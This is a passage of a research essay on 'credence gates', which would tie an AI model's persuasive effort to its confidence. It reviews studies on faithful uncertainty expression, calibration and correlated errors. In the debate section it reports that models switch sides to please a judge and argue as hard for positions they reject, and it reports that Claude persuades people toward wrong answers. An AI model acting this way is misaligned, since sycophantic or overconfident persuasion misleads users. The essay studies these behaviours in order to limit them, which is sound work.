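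Claude used more "maximizers", words such as "absolutely" and "completely", than the human persuaders did, and quiz takers complied more with persuaders who used them often. In the researchers' statistical model, Claude's greater use of maximizers explained about 1.5 points of its nearly 8-point lead. Claude also used fewer hedges, such as "maybe", but hedging had no detectable effect on compliance. DeepSeek v3, which the researchers tested in a follow-up, used maximizers even more than Claude but was less persuasive overall.

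The analysis was exploratory and counted words regardless of context, so it would treat "I'm not completely sure" as a sign of conviction. It suggests that removing emphatic words would slightly weaken a model's influence, and that adding cautious words might not weaken it at all.

Arguing confidently for wrong answers made Claude less persuasive over time. Its lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question, but the decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. When quiz takers remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they complied 60.5% of the time afterwards, compared with 72.6% otherwise. A gate that kept a model from arguing for claims it doubted might therefore make people more willing to listen when it was sure, at least if they knew enough to notice its mistakes.

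### Sounding sure and trying hard

Decisiveness is how certain a statement sounds to a reader, judged from its wording alone. It is only one part of persuasive effort, and either can be high when the other is low. Suppose a user says that a nightly glass of red wine is good for the heart, and the model replies, "I could easily be wrong, but it probably isn't." It then summarises nine studies, answers each of the user's objections, and brings the subject up again the next day when the user asks for help with a shopping list. Every sentence about the wine is tentative, but the model is trying very hard to persuade the user. A model that answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia sounds entirely certain but is making no effort to persuade anyone.

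A rule that only matched a model's tone to its credence would allow the whole campaign against the wine. The campaign might well succeed, since facts seem to matter a lot and hedging seems to matter little. A credence gate therefore has to control more than tone. But researchers have compared tone with models' beliefs more carefully than they have any other part of effort, so it offers the best evidence on whether any part already follows credence.

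Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, introduced the standard measure. They treat a response as a series of *N* assertions. Each has a decisiveness, dec, which is the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone. Each also has an intrinsic confidence, conf, which estimates the model's credence from how often its resampled answers agree with the assertion. The response's faithfulness is one minus the average gap:

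faithfulness = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ |dec(*A*ₙ) − conf(*A*ₙ)|

Suppose a model writes, "Mount Elbrus is in the Caucasus and is 5,642 metres high." Both assertions sound certain, with a decisiveness of 0.95. When asked again, the model always gives the same location, so its intrinsic confidence in the location is 1. It gives the same height only 45% of the time, so its confidence in the height is 0.45. The gaps between decisiveness and confidence are 0.05 and 0.50, which average 0.275, so the response scores 1 − 0.275 = 0.725.

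A plain average of such scores favours models that are usually confident. A model that always sounds certain and has an average intrinsic confidence of 0.9 scores 0.9 without adjusting its tone. Yona and colleagues therefore use a second score, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bands of intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and average the ten results, so that low-confidence answers count as much as high-confidence ones.

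On this score, a model that always sounds completely certain gets 0.5. When its intrinsic confidence is *v*, the gap is 1 − *v* and its faithfulness is *v*, and the average of *v* from 0 to 1 is one half. That is the usual sense in which 0.5 means no relation between tone and confidence. But a score above 0.5 doesn't prove that there is a relation. A model that used the same decisiveness *d* for everything would score

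1 − (*d*² + (1 − *d*)²) / 2,

which gives these values:

| Decisiveness of every answer | cMFG |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model could therefore reach 0.75 by sounding half sure about everything, although users could not judge from its tone how confident it was in any particular answer.

### How well tone follows credence

Yona, Aharoni and Geva tested five models from Google and OpenAI on factual questions. Without special instructions, none of the models hedged, and their cMFG scores lay between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra. But in two of the best results, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, because the models often hedged answers they were sure of and stated doubtful ones flatly.

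Newer models have not improved much on this. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, report that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, and conclude that the models' expressed uncertainty follows their intrinsic confidence only weakly. But a model that always used the same tone could score anywhere in that range, so the scores alone cannot establish even a weak relation.

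Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested more directly whether a model's hedges reflect its confidence. They allowed for a model using words such as "perhaps" differently from people but consistently. For 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they calculated the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences containing each hedge. These averages were fairly stable within one kind of task but less stable across tasks, and different hedges tended to have similar averages.

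Most models kept their hedges in roughly the same order across tasks, but much of this consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the orderings was 0.88 with unhedged sentences included and 0.27 without them. Many models seem able to signal whether they have doubts, but not reliably how much doubt they have. A gate that inferred credence from a model's ordinary hedges would be just as imprecise.

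Better prompts help some models. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used a model to write instructions that told other models to reflect on their own confidence and put it into words. These instructions improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time. Ordinary requests to express uncertainty gave only marginal gains. Methods designed to match confidence to accuracy sometimes made faithfulness worse. The two goals can conflict when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because matching accuracy requires a low confidence score while faithfulness requires sounding certain.

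Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, found that the prompts from *MetaFaith* largely failed on reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. They also found that training a model to reason did not by itself make its tone more faithful. Yona, Geva and Matias are more hopeful, and cite work in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Gani and colleagues estimated intrinsic confidence from resampling, word probabilities and activations, and the three methods often gave different results for the same chain of reasoning.

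An alternative is to train a model directly to hedge, and Yona, Geva and Matias describe early results as promising. They also point out that training examples are fixed in advance, whereas the right amount of doubt depends on what the model knows at the time. If an example has the model say "I'm not sure" about something it does know, the training teaches it to fake doubt. Training a credence gate on fixed examples of restrained and forceful argument would have the same problem.

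### Whether models argue better for what they believe

Even if a model's tone doesn't follow its credence, its arguments might. The model might find better arguments for claims it believes, or put more effort into presenting them, without being told to. Carro and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*.

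They began with 300 questions that have no agreed answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The rest were matters of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each question five times, and took each model's most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

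The models argued about these questions in two settings. In a debate, two models defended opposite answers for three turns each, with about 200 words per turn. In a consultancy, one model argued for an answer with no opponent, and the judge asked it questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, judged both. Each model sometimes argued for the side it believed and sometimes for the other.

The researchers summarised the debates with Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

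1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)),

so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. When both sides wrote their arguments at the same time, o3 had a rating of 111, Claude Sonnet 4 had 13, GPT-4o had −35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88. Carro and colleagues then rated each model as if it were two debaters, one arguing for its beliefs and one against them. All four did better when they argued for what they believed, though the size of the difference varied from model to model. The consultancies showed the same pattern.

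Persuasion already appears to follow belief to some extent, but the judge's own views could explain this. The judge chose the same answer to a given question in about 78% of consultancies and 85% of debates, regardless of who argued for it and how. The four models also tended to agree with one another. For instance, they all sided with the law whenever keeping a promise meant breaking it. If the judge shared these views, models would win more often on the side they believed even if they argued both sides equally well. Ruling this out would require questions on which the debaters disagree and a judge whose opinion the researchers had measured beforehand.

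A second judge, GPT-5-chat, gave a very different verdict. Carro and colleagues showed it pairs of arguments that a single model had written for opposite answers to the same question, without revealing which answer the model believed. GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments *against* the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The researchers note that human liars often tell longer and more elaborate stories because lying takes more mental work, but doubt that the comparison carries over to AI. A simpler possibility is that the unpopular side of a moral question needs more explanation.

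These models put no less effort into arguing for positions they rejected, and if anything offered more evidence for them, so a developer can't count on a model's disbelief to weaken its case.

Both judges were language models, which may respond to arguments differently from people and may favour writing that resembles their own. The debaters were told to win within a fixed number of words, so the experiment measured how well they did, not how much effort they would choose to make in an ordinary conversation. Because the questions have no agreed answers, the results can't show whether arguing from belief brings a judge closer to the truth. Testing that would take consultancies on questions with known answers.

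The belief measurements also had no middle range. Carro and colleagues told the models to take a clear side, and on the questions they kept, the models gave almost the same answer every time. A model that leaned only slightly towards an answer could have looked certain of it. So the study compares belief with disbelief, and it can't show whether a model argues harder at a credence of 0.95 than at 0.6, which is the difference a credence gate depends on.

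Before some of the debates and consultancies, the researchers let a model choose which side to defend. The models rarely departed from their earlier answers when told nothing about the judge. But all four switched sides far more often when the judge was described as someone likely to hold the opposite view, such as a vindictive person who approves of vigilante justice. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini switched more without an opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more with one. Switching was pointless as a tactic because the real judge was told to be objective and never adopted the described persona.

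The models had been told to win, which gave them a reason to side with the judge that they would not have in an ordinary conversation. But users often reveal what they think, and these models readily gave up their own answer when they had information about a listener's views. The side a model takes in front of a user is therefore poor evidence of its credence, and a gate should measure that credence before the model has information about the user's views.

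## When a credence gate moves people toward the truth

A credence gate is worth having only if the people a model argues with end up with more accurate beliefs than they would have had without the gate. Simple algebra shows when that happens, and recent measurements of leading models help estimate the quantities involved.

### The net shift

Of the claims to which a model gives credence *c*, a share *a*(*c*) are true. If the model is calibrated, *a*(*c*) equals *c*. The gate sets the model's persuasive effort to *g*(*c*), and the simplest assumption is that a listener's belief moves by *k*·*g*(*c*), where *k* is a constant.

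1. With probability *a*(*c*) the claim is true, and the listener moves *k*·*g*(*c*) toward the truth.
2. With probability 1 − *a*(*c*) the claim is false, and the listener moves the same distance away from it.
3. The expected net shift toward the truth is therefore

*k*·*g*(*c*)·*a*(*c*) − *k*·*g*(*c*)·(1 − *a*(*c*)) = *k*·*g*(*c*)·(2*a*(*c*) − 1).

The net shift is positive whenever *a*(*c*) is above 0.5. It is 80% of the total movement when *a*(*c*) is 0.9, but only 10% when *a*(*c*) is 0.55.

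The derivation assumes that false claims are as easy to argue for as true ones. That was roughly true for GPT-4o without guardrails, but not after Costello and colleagues told it to use only accurate facts. With that instruction, it moved people 11.2 points when it argued for the truth and 4.8 points when it argued against it, which lowers the break-even credence from 0.5 to 4.8/(11.2 + 4.8) = 0.30. That experiment was about conspiracy theories, which are an unusual case, so 0.5 is safer for most subjects.

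### Weighing harm

Misleading someone is often worse than informing someone is good. If a shift toward falsehood is λ times as bad as an equal shift toward the truth is good, the expected value of arguing is

*k*·*g*(*c*)·[*a*(*c*) − λ(1 − *a*(*c*))],

which is positive only when

*a*(*c*) > λ/(1 + λ).

| λ | Accuracy above which arguing pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |

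*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same rule for tests of language models. A correct answer scores 1 point, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. A penalty of 9 points gives a threshold of 0.9.

λ can't be measured, so a developer would have to choose it for each subject. It should be high for drug doses and low for the plots of old films. The threshold applies to *a*(*c*), the model's actual accuracy, not to its credence. If λ is 9 and a model is right only 80% of the time when its credence is 0.95, it shouldn't argue for claims at that credence.

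### An invented example

Suppose a model discusses 1,000 questions, each with a different undecided user. It has a credence of 0.95 in each of its answers to 600 of the questions, and 90% of those answers are correct. It has a credence of 0.6 in each of its answers to the other 400, and 55% of those are correct. Each conversation at ordinary effort moves the user one unit toward the model's answer.

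Without a gate, 760 units of movement (540 + 220) go toward the truth and 240 (60 + 180) go away from it. A limit version with a cut-off at 0.8 stops the model from arguing about the 400 doubtful questions, which leaves 540 units toward the truth and 60 away. The licence version has the same cut-off but doubles the model's effort above it.

| | Toward the truth | Away from it | Net value, λ = 1 | Net value, λ = 3 | Net value, λ = 10 |
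|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 760 | 240 | 520 | 40 | −1,640 |
| Limit version | 540 | 60 | 480 | 360 | −60 |
| Licence version | 1,080 | 120 | 960 | 720 | −120 |

If λ is 1, the limit version does slightly worse than no gate, because a model that is right 55% of the time still does a little good on average. But the limit version cuts harm by three quarters, and it does better than no gate once λ exceeds about 1.2. The licence version pushes the same 60 users toward falsehood twice as hard, and it doubles the limit version's overall effect, whether good or bad.

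On these figures, the licence looks worthwhile for any λ below 9. Because net value is proportional to effort, the best policy under the formula is as much effort as possible above the threshold and none below it. Two of the formula's assumptions make that conclusion doubtful.

One assumption is that doubling effort doubles the shift. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' estimates for the most persuasive conditions, making four times as many factual claims was associated with only about 70% more change in agreement.

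The other is that every unit of movement matters equally. Moving someone from 0.9 to 1 counts for as much as moving them from 0.5 to 0.6, even if the evidence supports only 0.9. The Brier score avoids this. It is the squared gap between a person's credence and the truth, counted as 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. If a claim is true with probability *a*, a listener with credence *b* has an expected score of

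*a*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *a*)*b*².

The derivative with respect to *b* is 2(*b* − *a*), so the listener's best credence is *a*, and pushing the listener past *a* does harm on average.

Consider a user who starts at 0.5, where the score is 0.25 either way. The table shows how much a push changes the score.

| Push | Improvement if the claim is true | Damage if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
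| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Doubling the push less than doubles the benefit and more than doubles the damage. For the 600 confident answers, the expected gain still rises from 0.07 to 0.12 per conversation, so the licence helps, but less than the first table suggests. For the 400 doubtful answers, a push of 0.1 has an average gain of zero, so by this measure the limit version gives up no benefit.

### How accurate leading models are when they are sure

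All of this depends on *a*(*c*) near the top of the scale, and recent measurements of it vary widely. Most of them measure credence by prompting the model for a number.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), six leading models answered 41 questions, three times each, by searching invented finance and insurance documents. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of 90 or more, its confidence averaged about 98, but it was right 81% to 83% of the time. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stated a confidence in that range, its confidence averaged about 94 and it was right 89% to 95% of the time, with the lower figure when irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers over details such as date formats, so the real accuracies were probably somewhat higher.

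A gate also makes a difference only if some answers fall below its cut-off. When the folder held only relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of at least 90%, so a cut-off of 80% would have let every answer through, including the wrong ones. Fable 5's confidence varied more, and its answers with confidence in the 80s were right only 65% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol is not overconfident about everything. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether models can tell AI-generated portraits from real ones, and found that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Models tested a month earlier were overconfident by as much as 29 points. So a developer can't measure *a*(*c*) on one kind of question and assume it holds for another.

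Difficulty explains part of the variation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models released in 2025 or earlier and found an average confidence of 88% and an average accuracy of 79%. In one task, a model guessed the age at which a person would die, then gave the probability that its guess was within a certain number of years. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the real probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. Like people, the models were overconfident when the task was hard and underconfident when it was easy, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A single cut-off will therefore tend to be too lenient on hard questions and too strict on easy ones.

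The gap can be very large on open research problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of proving or disproving. Its average estimate was 62%, and it settled about 10%. These estimates are credences about its own success, not about whether each conjecture is true. Because the model chose the problems, it also probably selected those on which it was most overconfident. Even so, a credence cut-off of 0.5 would have admitted all 100.

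Forecasts show a similar contrast. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 points on multiple-choice questions about scientific mechanisms. On questions about whether a future advance was feasible, the gap was 16 to 31 points for every model.

Choosing a better-calibrated model helps. On 200 multiple-choice questions, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found an average calibration gap of 7 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 34 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered the most questions correctly but had a gap of 9 points, so the most accurate model isn't necessarily the best one to gate.

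Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a factual test that lets models decline to answer, shows the same trade-off as the invented example. It subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is the net shift with λ set to 1. Claude Fable 5.1 got the most questions right, 68%, and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 22% and about 76% of its definite answers were right. The published scores for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%, for a net score of 54, and that about 93% of its definite answers were right. With λ at 3, the net scores would be about 2 for Fable 5.1 and 45 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Declining doubtful questions lost Gemini some correct answers but avoided most of the wrong ones, which is what the limit version is meant to do.

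### When the user disagrees

These accuracies cover every question a model answers, but persuasion matters most when the user thinks the model is wrong. Suppose that on some kind of yes-or-no question the model is right with probability *a* and the user with probability *u*, and that their errors are independent. They can disagree in two ways:

- The model is right and the user is wrong, with probability *a*(1 − *u*).
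- The user is right and the model is wrong, with probability *u*(1 − *a*).

The model is therefore right in this share of their disagreements:

*a*(1 − *u*) / [*a*(1 − *u*) + *u*(1 − *a*)].

This amounts to dividing the model's odds of being right by the user's. A model with an accuracy of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1. If the user has the same odds, the result is 1 to 1, so the disagreement gives no reason to favour either of them. The last column of the table shows how accurate the model would have to be overall for arguing to be worthwhile when λ is 3.

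| User's accuracy | Share of disagreements in which a 90% accurate model is right | Model accuracy needed if λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 79% | 88% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 96% |
| 0.95 | 32% | 98% |

The relevant *u* is the user's accuracy on the kind of question being discussed. An electrician may be right 95% of the time about the wiring in a house they have worked on, but 50% of the time about drug interactions. A model with a credence of 0.9 should argue with the electrician about drug interactions, but mostly ask questions when they disagree about the wiring. If a question has more than two possible answers, the model and the user can disagree and both be wrong, which further lowers the share of disagreements in which the model is right.

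Independence is a strong assumption, because people and models learn from many of the same sources and tend to find the same questions hard. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models err together, and it applies equally to a model and a user. If their error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

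*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

If the model is right on 90% of claims and the user on 70%, both are wrong on 3% of claims when their errors are independent and on about 7% when the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.3. With both accuracies fixed, each additional shared error removes one case in which only the model is wrong and one in which only the user is wrong. The model has fewer errors to begin with, so the share of disagreements in which it is right rises from 79% to 89%. If the user is right on 95% of claims, the same correlation lowers that share from 32% to 25%. A positive correlation therefore makes a disagreement stronger evidence for whichever side is usually more accurate. It also means that the two agree on more falsehoods, which a rule about arguing does not correct.

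The correlation is negative when a user knows most about the things the model gets wrong, such as their own town. A negative correlation is less of a concern than a user's high accuracy on a particular subject. Even if the model and the user with an accuracy of 0.7 never made the same mistake, the model would still be right in 75% of their disagreements.

A gate could account for this by adjusting the model's odds for what the user is likely to know. The adjustment should depend on the user's expertise or evidence, because objecting loudly doesn't make someone more likely to be right. The model will seldom know *u*, but it can ask how the user knows what they claim.

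Restraint isn't always best when an AI and a person disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) analysed ten datasets of people making decisions with AI advice. In 21% of all cases the AI disagreed with the person and was right, but people adopted its answer in only 34% of those, so they passed up a correct answer in about 14% of all cases. A licence is meant for these cases. But people in these studies had trouble telling correct advice from incorrect, so pressing harder would also lead them to accept some bad advice.

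### One model talking to many people

Suppose a million people ask the same yes-or-no question, and each consults a different adviser who is right 90% of the time. If the advisers' errors are independent, about 100,000 people will get the wrong answer to any given question. If everyone instead asks one model that is right on 90% of questions and always gives the same answer, all million people will get the wrong answer on 10% of questions and the right answer on the rest.

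The average number of people misled is the same, so the net-shift formula gives the same result for both situations. But with independent advisers, most of a misled person's friends and colleagues have heard the right answer and can correct them. Someone who asked nine such advisers and followed the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand questions. With a single model, asking nine times doesn't help, and everyone the user might check with has heard the same argument. A developer might reasonably set λ higher for a model with a large audience, because a shared error is harder to notice and undo.

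Models repeat mistakes across users. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers that 53 graduate students had collected by asking OpenAI's models hard science questions. Each student used their own prompts and drew 50 samples per question. On 28% of the questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed on a wrong answer for every student who tried the question. Only two or three students tried a typical question, and newer models have overtaken GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025. But the result shows that changing a prompt's wording often doesn't correct an error, and a gate that measures credence by resampling would also register errors this stable as certainty.

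A user who checks an answer with another company's model may get the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set (random guessing would give 33%) and 42% of the time on the other (random guessing would give 13%). More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

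Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much independent information a panel of models provides. If *n* models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)φ]

independent votes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their average correlation was 0.39, which makes them worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of additional models with that correlation could exceed 2.6. The majority was right 72% of the time, while independent models with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes on this and two similar tasks, although the "right" answer was itself the majority view of human annotators, which may flatter the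 people.

The size of the correlation depends on the task and on how researchers score the answers. Sánchez found an average correlation of 0.43 across six companies' models with the original grader and 0.21 after a provisional correction of the grader's mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found hardly any multiple-choice questions that every model got wrong. Arguments with users are usually open-ended, though, and on open-ended mathematics and coding problems the paper found several times more questions that every model got wrong than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest.

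Choosing models from different families doesn't solve the problem either. Gorbett and colleagues found that doing so lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one method of reading the models' activations, but the rate at which two models accepted the same false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that rate rose slightly.

Users therefore gain less from a second opinion than it seems. If two models are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is wrong about 1.2% of the time. If their errors have Kohli's correlation of 0.39, it is wrong about 5% of the time.

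## Reading credence from repeated answers and stated confidence

All of these formulas require an estimate of the model's credence. A developer who can only send the model questions and read its replies can estimate this in three main ways: counting how often repeated answers agree, measuring how far they differ in meaning, or asking the model to state its confidence.

### Repeated answers

Self-consistency is agreement among a model's answers when it is asked the same question many times. Suppose a developer asks a model ten times what year the first Tay Bridge collapsed. The model answers 1879, the correct year, eight times, and 1878 and 1880 once each. The share of answers that give a year serves as the model's credence in that year, so its credence in 1879 is 0.8. If a user insists on 1878, the model's credence in the user's claim is 0.1.

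Researchers first asked a model the same question repeatedly and kept the most common answer, which tends to be right more often than a single answer. As Ding points out, using agreement among the answers to measure confidence is a separate step that needs its own evidence.

Taking more samples makes the share more precise without correcting the model. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) separates the two sources of error. If a model gives some answer with probability *p*, and a developer estimates *p* from *n* samples, the expected squared gap between the estimate and the truth (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) is

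*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (*p* − truth)².

If the model gives a wrong answer 90% of the time, the expected squared error is 0.009 + 0.81 with ten samples and 0.0009 + 0.81 with a hundred, so the extra ninety samples remove only about 1% of the error.

Counting also requires software that can tell when two answers are the same. "1879" and "It fell in December 1879" are different strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy, which dates from 2023, handles this in three steps, as *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) explains: sample several answers, group those with the same meaning, and measure how widely the answers spread over the groups. A model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another does the grouping, and it puts two answers together if each implies the other. If *p*ₖ is the share of answers in group *k*, the entropy is

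*H* = −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ.

For the Tay Bridge answers, this gives

*H* = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.18 + 0.23 + 0.23 = 0.64 nats,

where a nat is the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten identical answers give −1 × ln 1 = 0.

| How ten answers split | Semantic entropy | Largest share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.8 |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| All different | 2.30 | 0.1 |

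The second and third rows have almost the same entropy, although a gate should treat them very differently. Entropy also doesn't show which answer the model prefers. It works as a general warning that the model is unsure, but a gate for a particular claim should use that claim's share of the answers.

### Asking the model

Stated confidence takes one extra question instead of ten or more. The developer can ask for a percentage or a verbal category. The developer can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability the model gives to the word "true". Researchers introduced this second method, called P(True), in 2022.

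Neither stated confidence nor P(True) has a clear advantage over resampling (self-consistency). Ding compared all three on 50 hard science questions with GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). With so few questions, those differences could easily be due to chance. A combination of the readings was much better calibrated than any single one.

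Models' stated confidence shows signs of improving. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had models judge whether a text was faithful to its source article, and found that newer proprietary models' verdicts fitted their stated confidence better than older ones' did. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' tests, the larger model in a generation always had the better Brier score, and GPT-5 did worse at its low reasoning setting (0.141) than at its standard one (0.117). But some current models still give nearly every answer a confidence above 90%, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Sánchez's test.

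### Rewording and denying the claim

The simplest way to check a reading without knowing the right answer is to reword the question and see whether the credence changes. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found that switching between equivalent prompts changed P(True) by 4 to 8 points on average for a DeepSeek model and a Claude Sonnet model, and moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8. If a model argued only for claims above that threshold, the wording of the prompt would determine whether it argued for those claims.

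*Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) found that ordinary paraphrases had mostly harmless effects on the measured credence, but reordering the same evidence changed it. Order also matters in multiple-choice questions. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of questions, so much of its apparent certainty was about an option's position in the list. Averaging over several wordings and orders reduces these effects, and a gate could limit persuasion when the results vary widely.

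Another check uses the claim's denial. Exactly one of the two is true, so

credence in the claim + credence in its denial = 1.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the reason the rule should hold even when the two figures come from separate prompts. A coherent set of credences must fit a single probability distribution over the ways the world could be, and a second prompt only produces another estimate from that distribution. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to the claim that a food additive is safe and 0.4 to the claim that it isn't. The figures add up to 1.3. One simple repair is to average the direct reading with the one implied by the denial:

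(0.9 + (1 − 0.4)) / 2 = 0.75.

With a cut-off of 0.8, the repaired reading would have stopped the model from arguing that the additive is safe, which the first reading alone would have allowed.

Models' related probability estimates are usually slightly incoherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested such estimates against four coherence conditions, and at most 0.21% of the measured pairs satisfied all four exactly. But for a typical model, the estimates had to be adjusted by only 1.5 points to become coherent on city locations, 5.2 on medical uses of drugs and 6.2 on word definitions.

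Asking a model about both a claim and its denial is most useful when the model tends to say yes. If it says yes both when asked whether 61 is below 72 and when asked whether 61 is above 72, one answer must be wrong, and software can flag the contradiction without comparing the numbers. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found that, using their unadjusted yes-or-no verdicts, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of false claims on average. The figure was 13.3% after the researchers raised the threshold for a "yes" to match the acceptance rate of a classifier that read the models' activations.

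The check can't detect a model that accepts a false claim and rejects its true denial, because a probability of 0.97 for the first and 0.03 for the second still sum to 1. After the same correction, contradictions accounted for 30% to 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted, depending on the dataset. Coherence is therefore a reason to trust that a reading measures something stable, but it is weak evidence that the claim is true.

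### Errors that never vary

The same weakness affects repeated answers. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied wrong answers that a model gives every time. They recorded the answer a model produced when it always chose the most probable next word, then drew 15 more with some randomness. They counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and as an inconsistent error if any differed in meaning.

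They counted both kinds of error on trivia and science questions in nine Qwen and Llama models, which ranged from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Inconsistent errors became much rarer as models grew. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of the larger models' errors.

Tan and colleagues then tested four kinds of error detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They scored each detector by the chance that it would rate a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table gives the range of scores across models and question sets. They trained the classifiers in the last two rows on one question set and tested them on the other.

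| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the answer's words | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier on the model's activations | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Classifiers on that model's and a second model's activations | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy was the best of the three output-based methods on inconsistent errors and the worst on self-consistent ones, where it did worse than guessing in six of eight tests. This nearly follows from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy near zero, while some correct answers vary a little, so the detector tends to rate the correct answers as more likely to be wrong. P(True) did better on self-consistent errors, and the activations contained more information about them than any of the outputs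 did.

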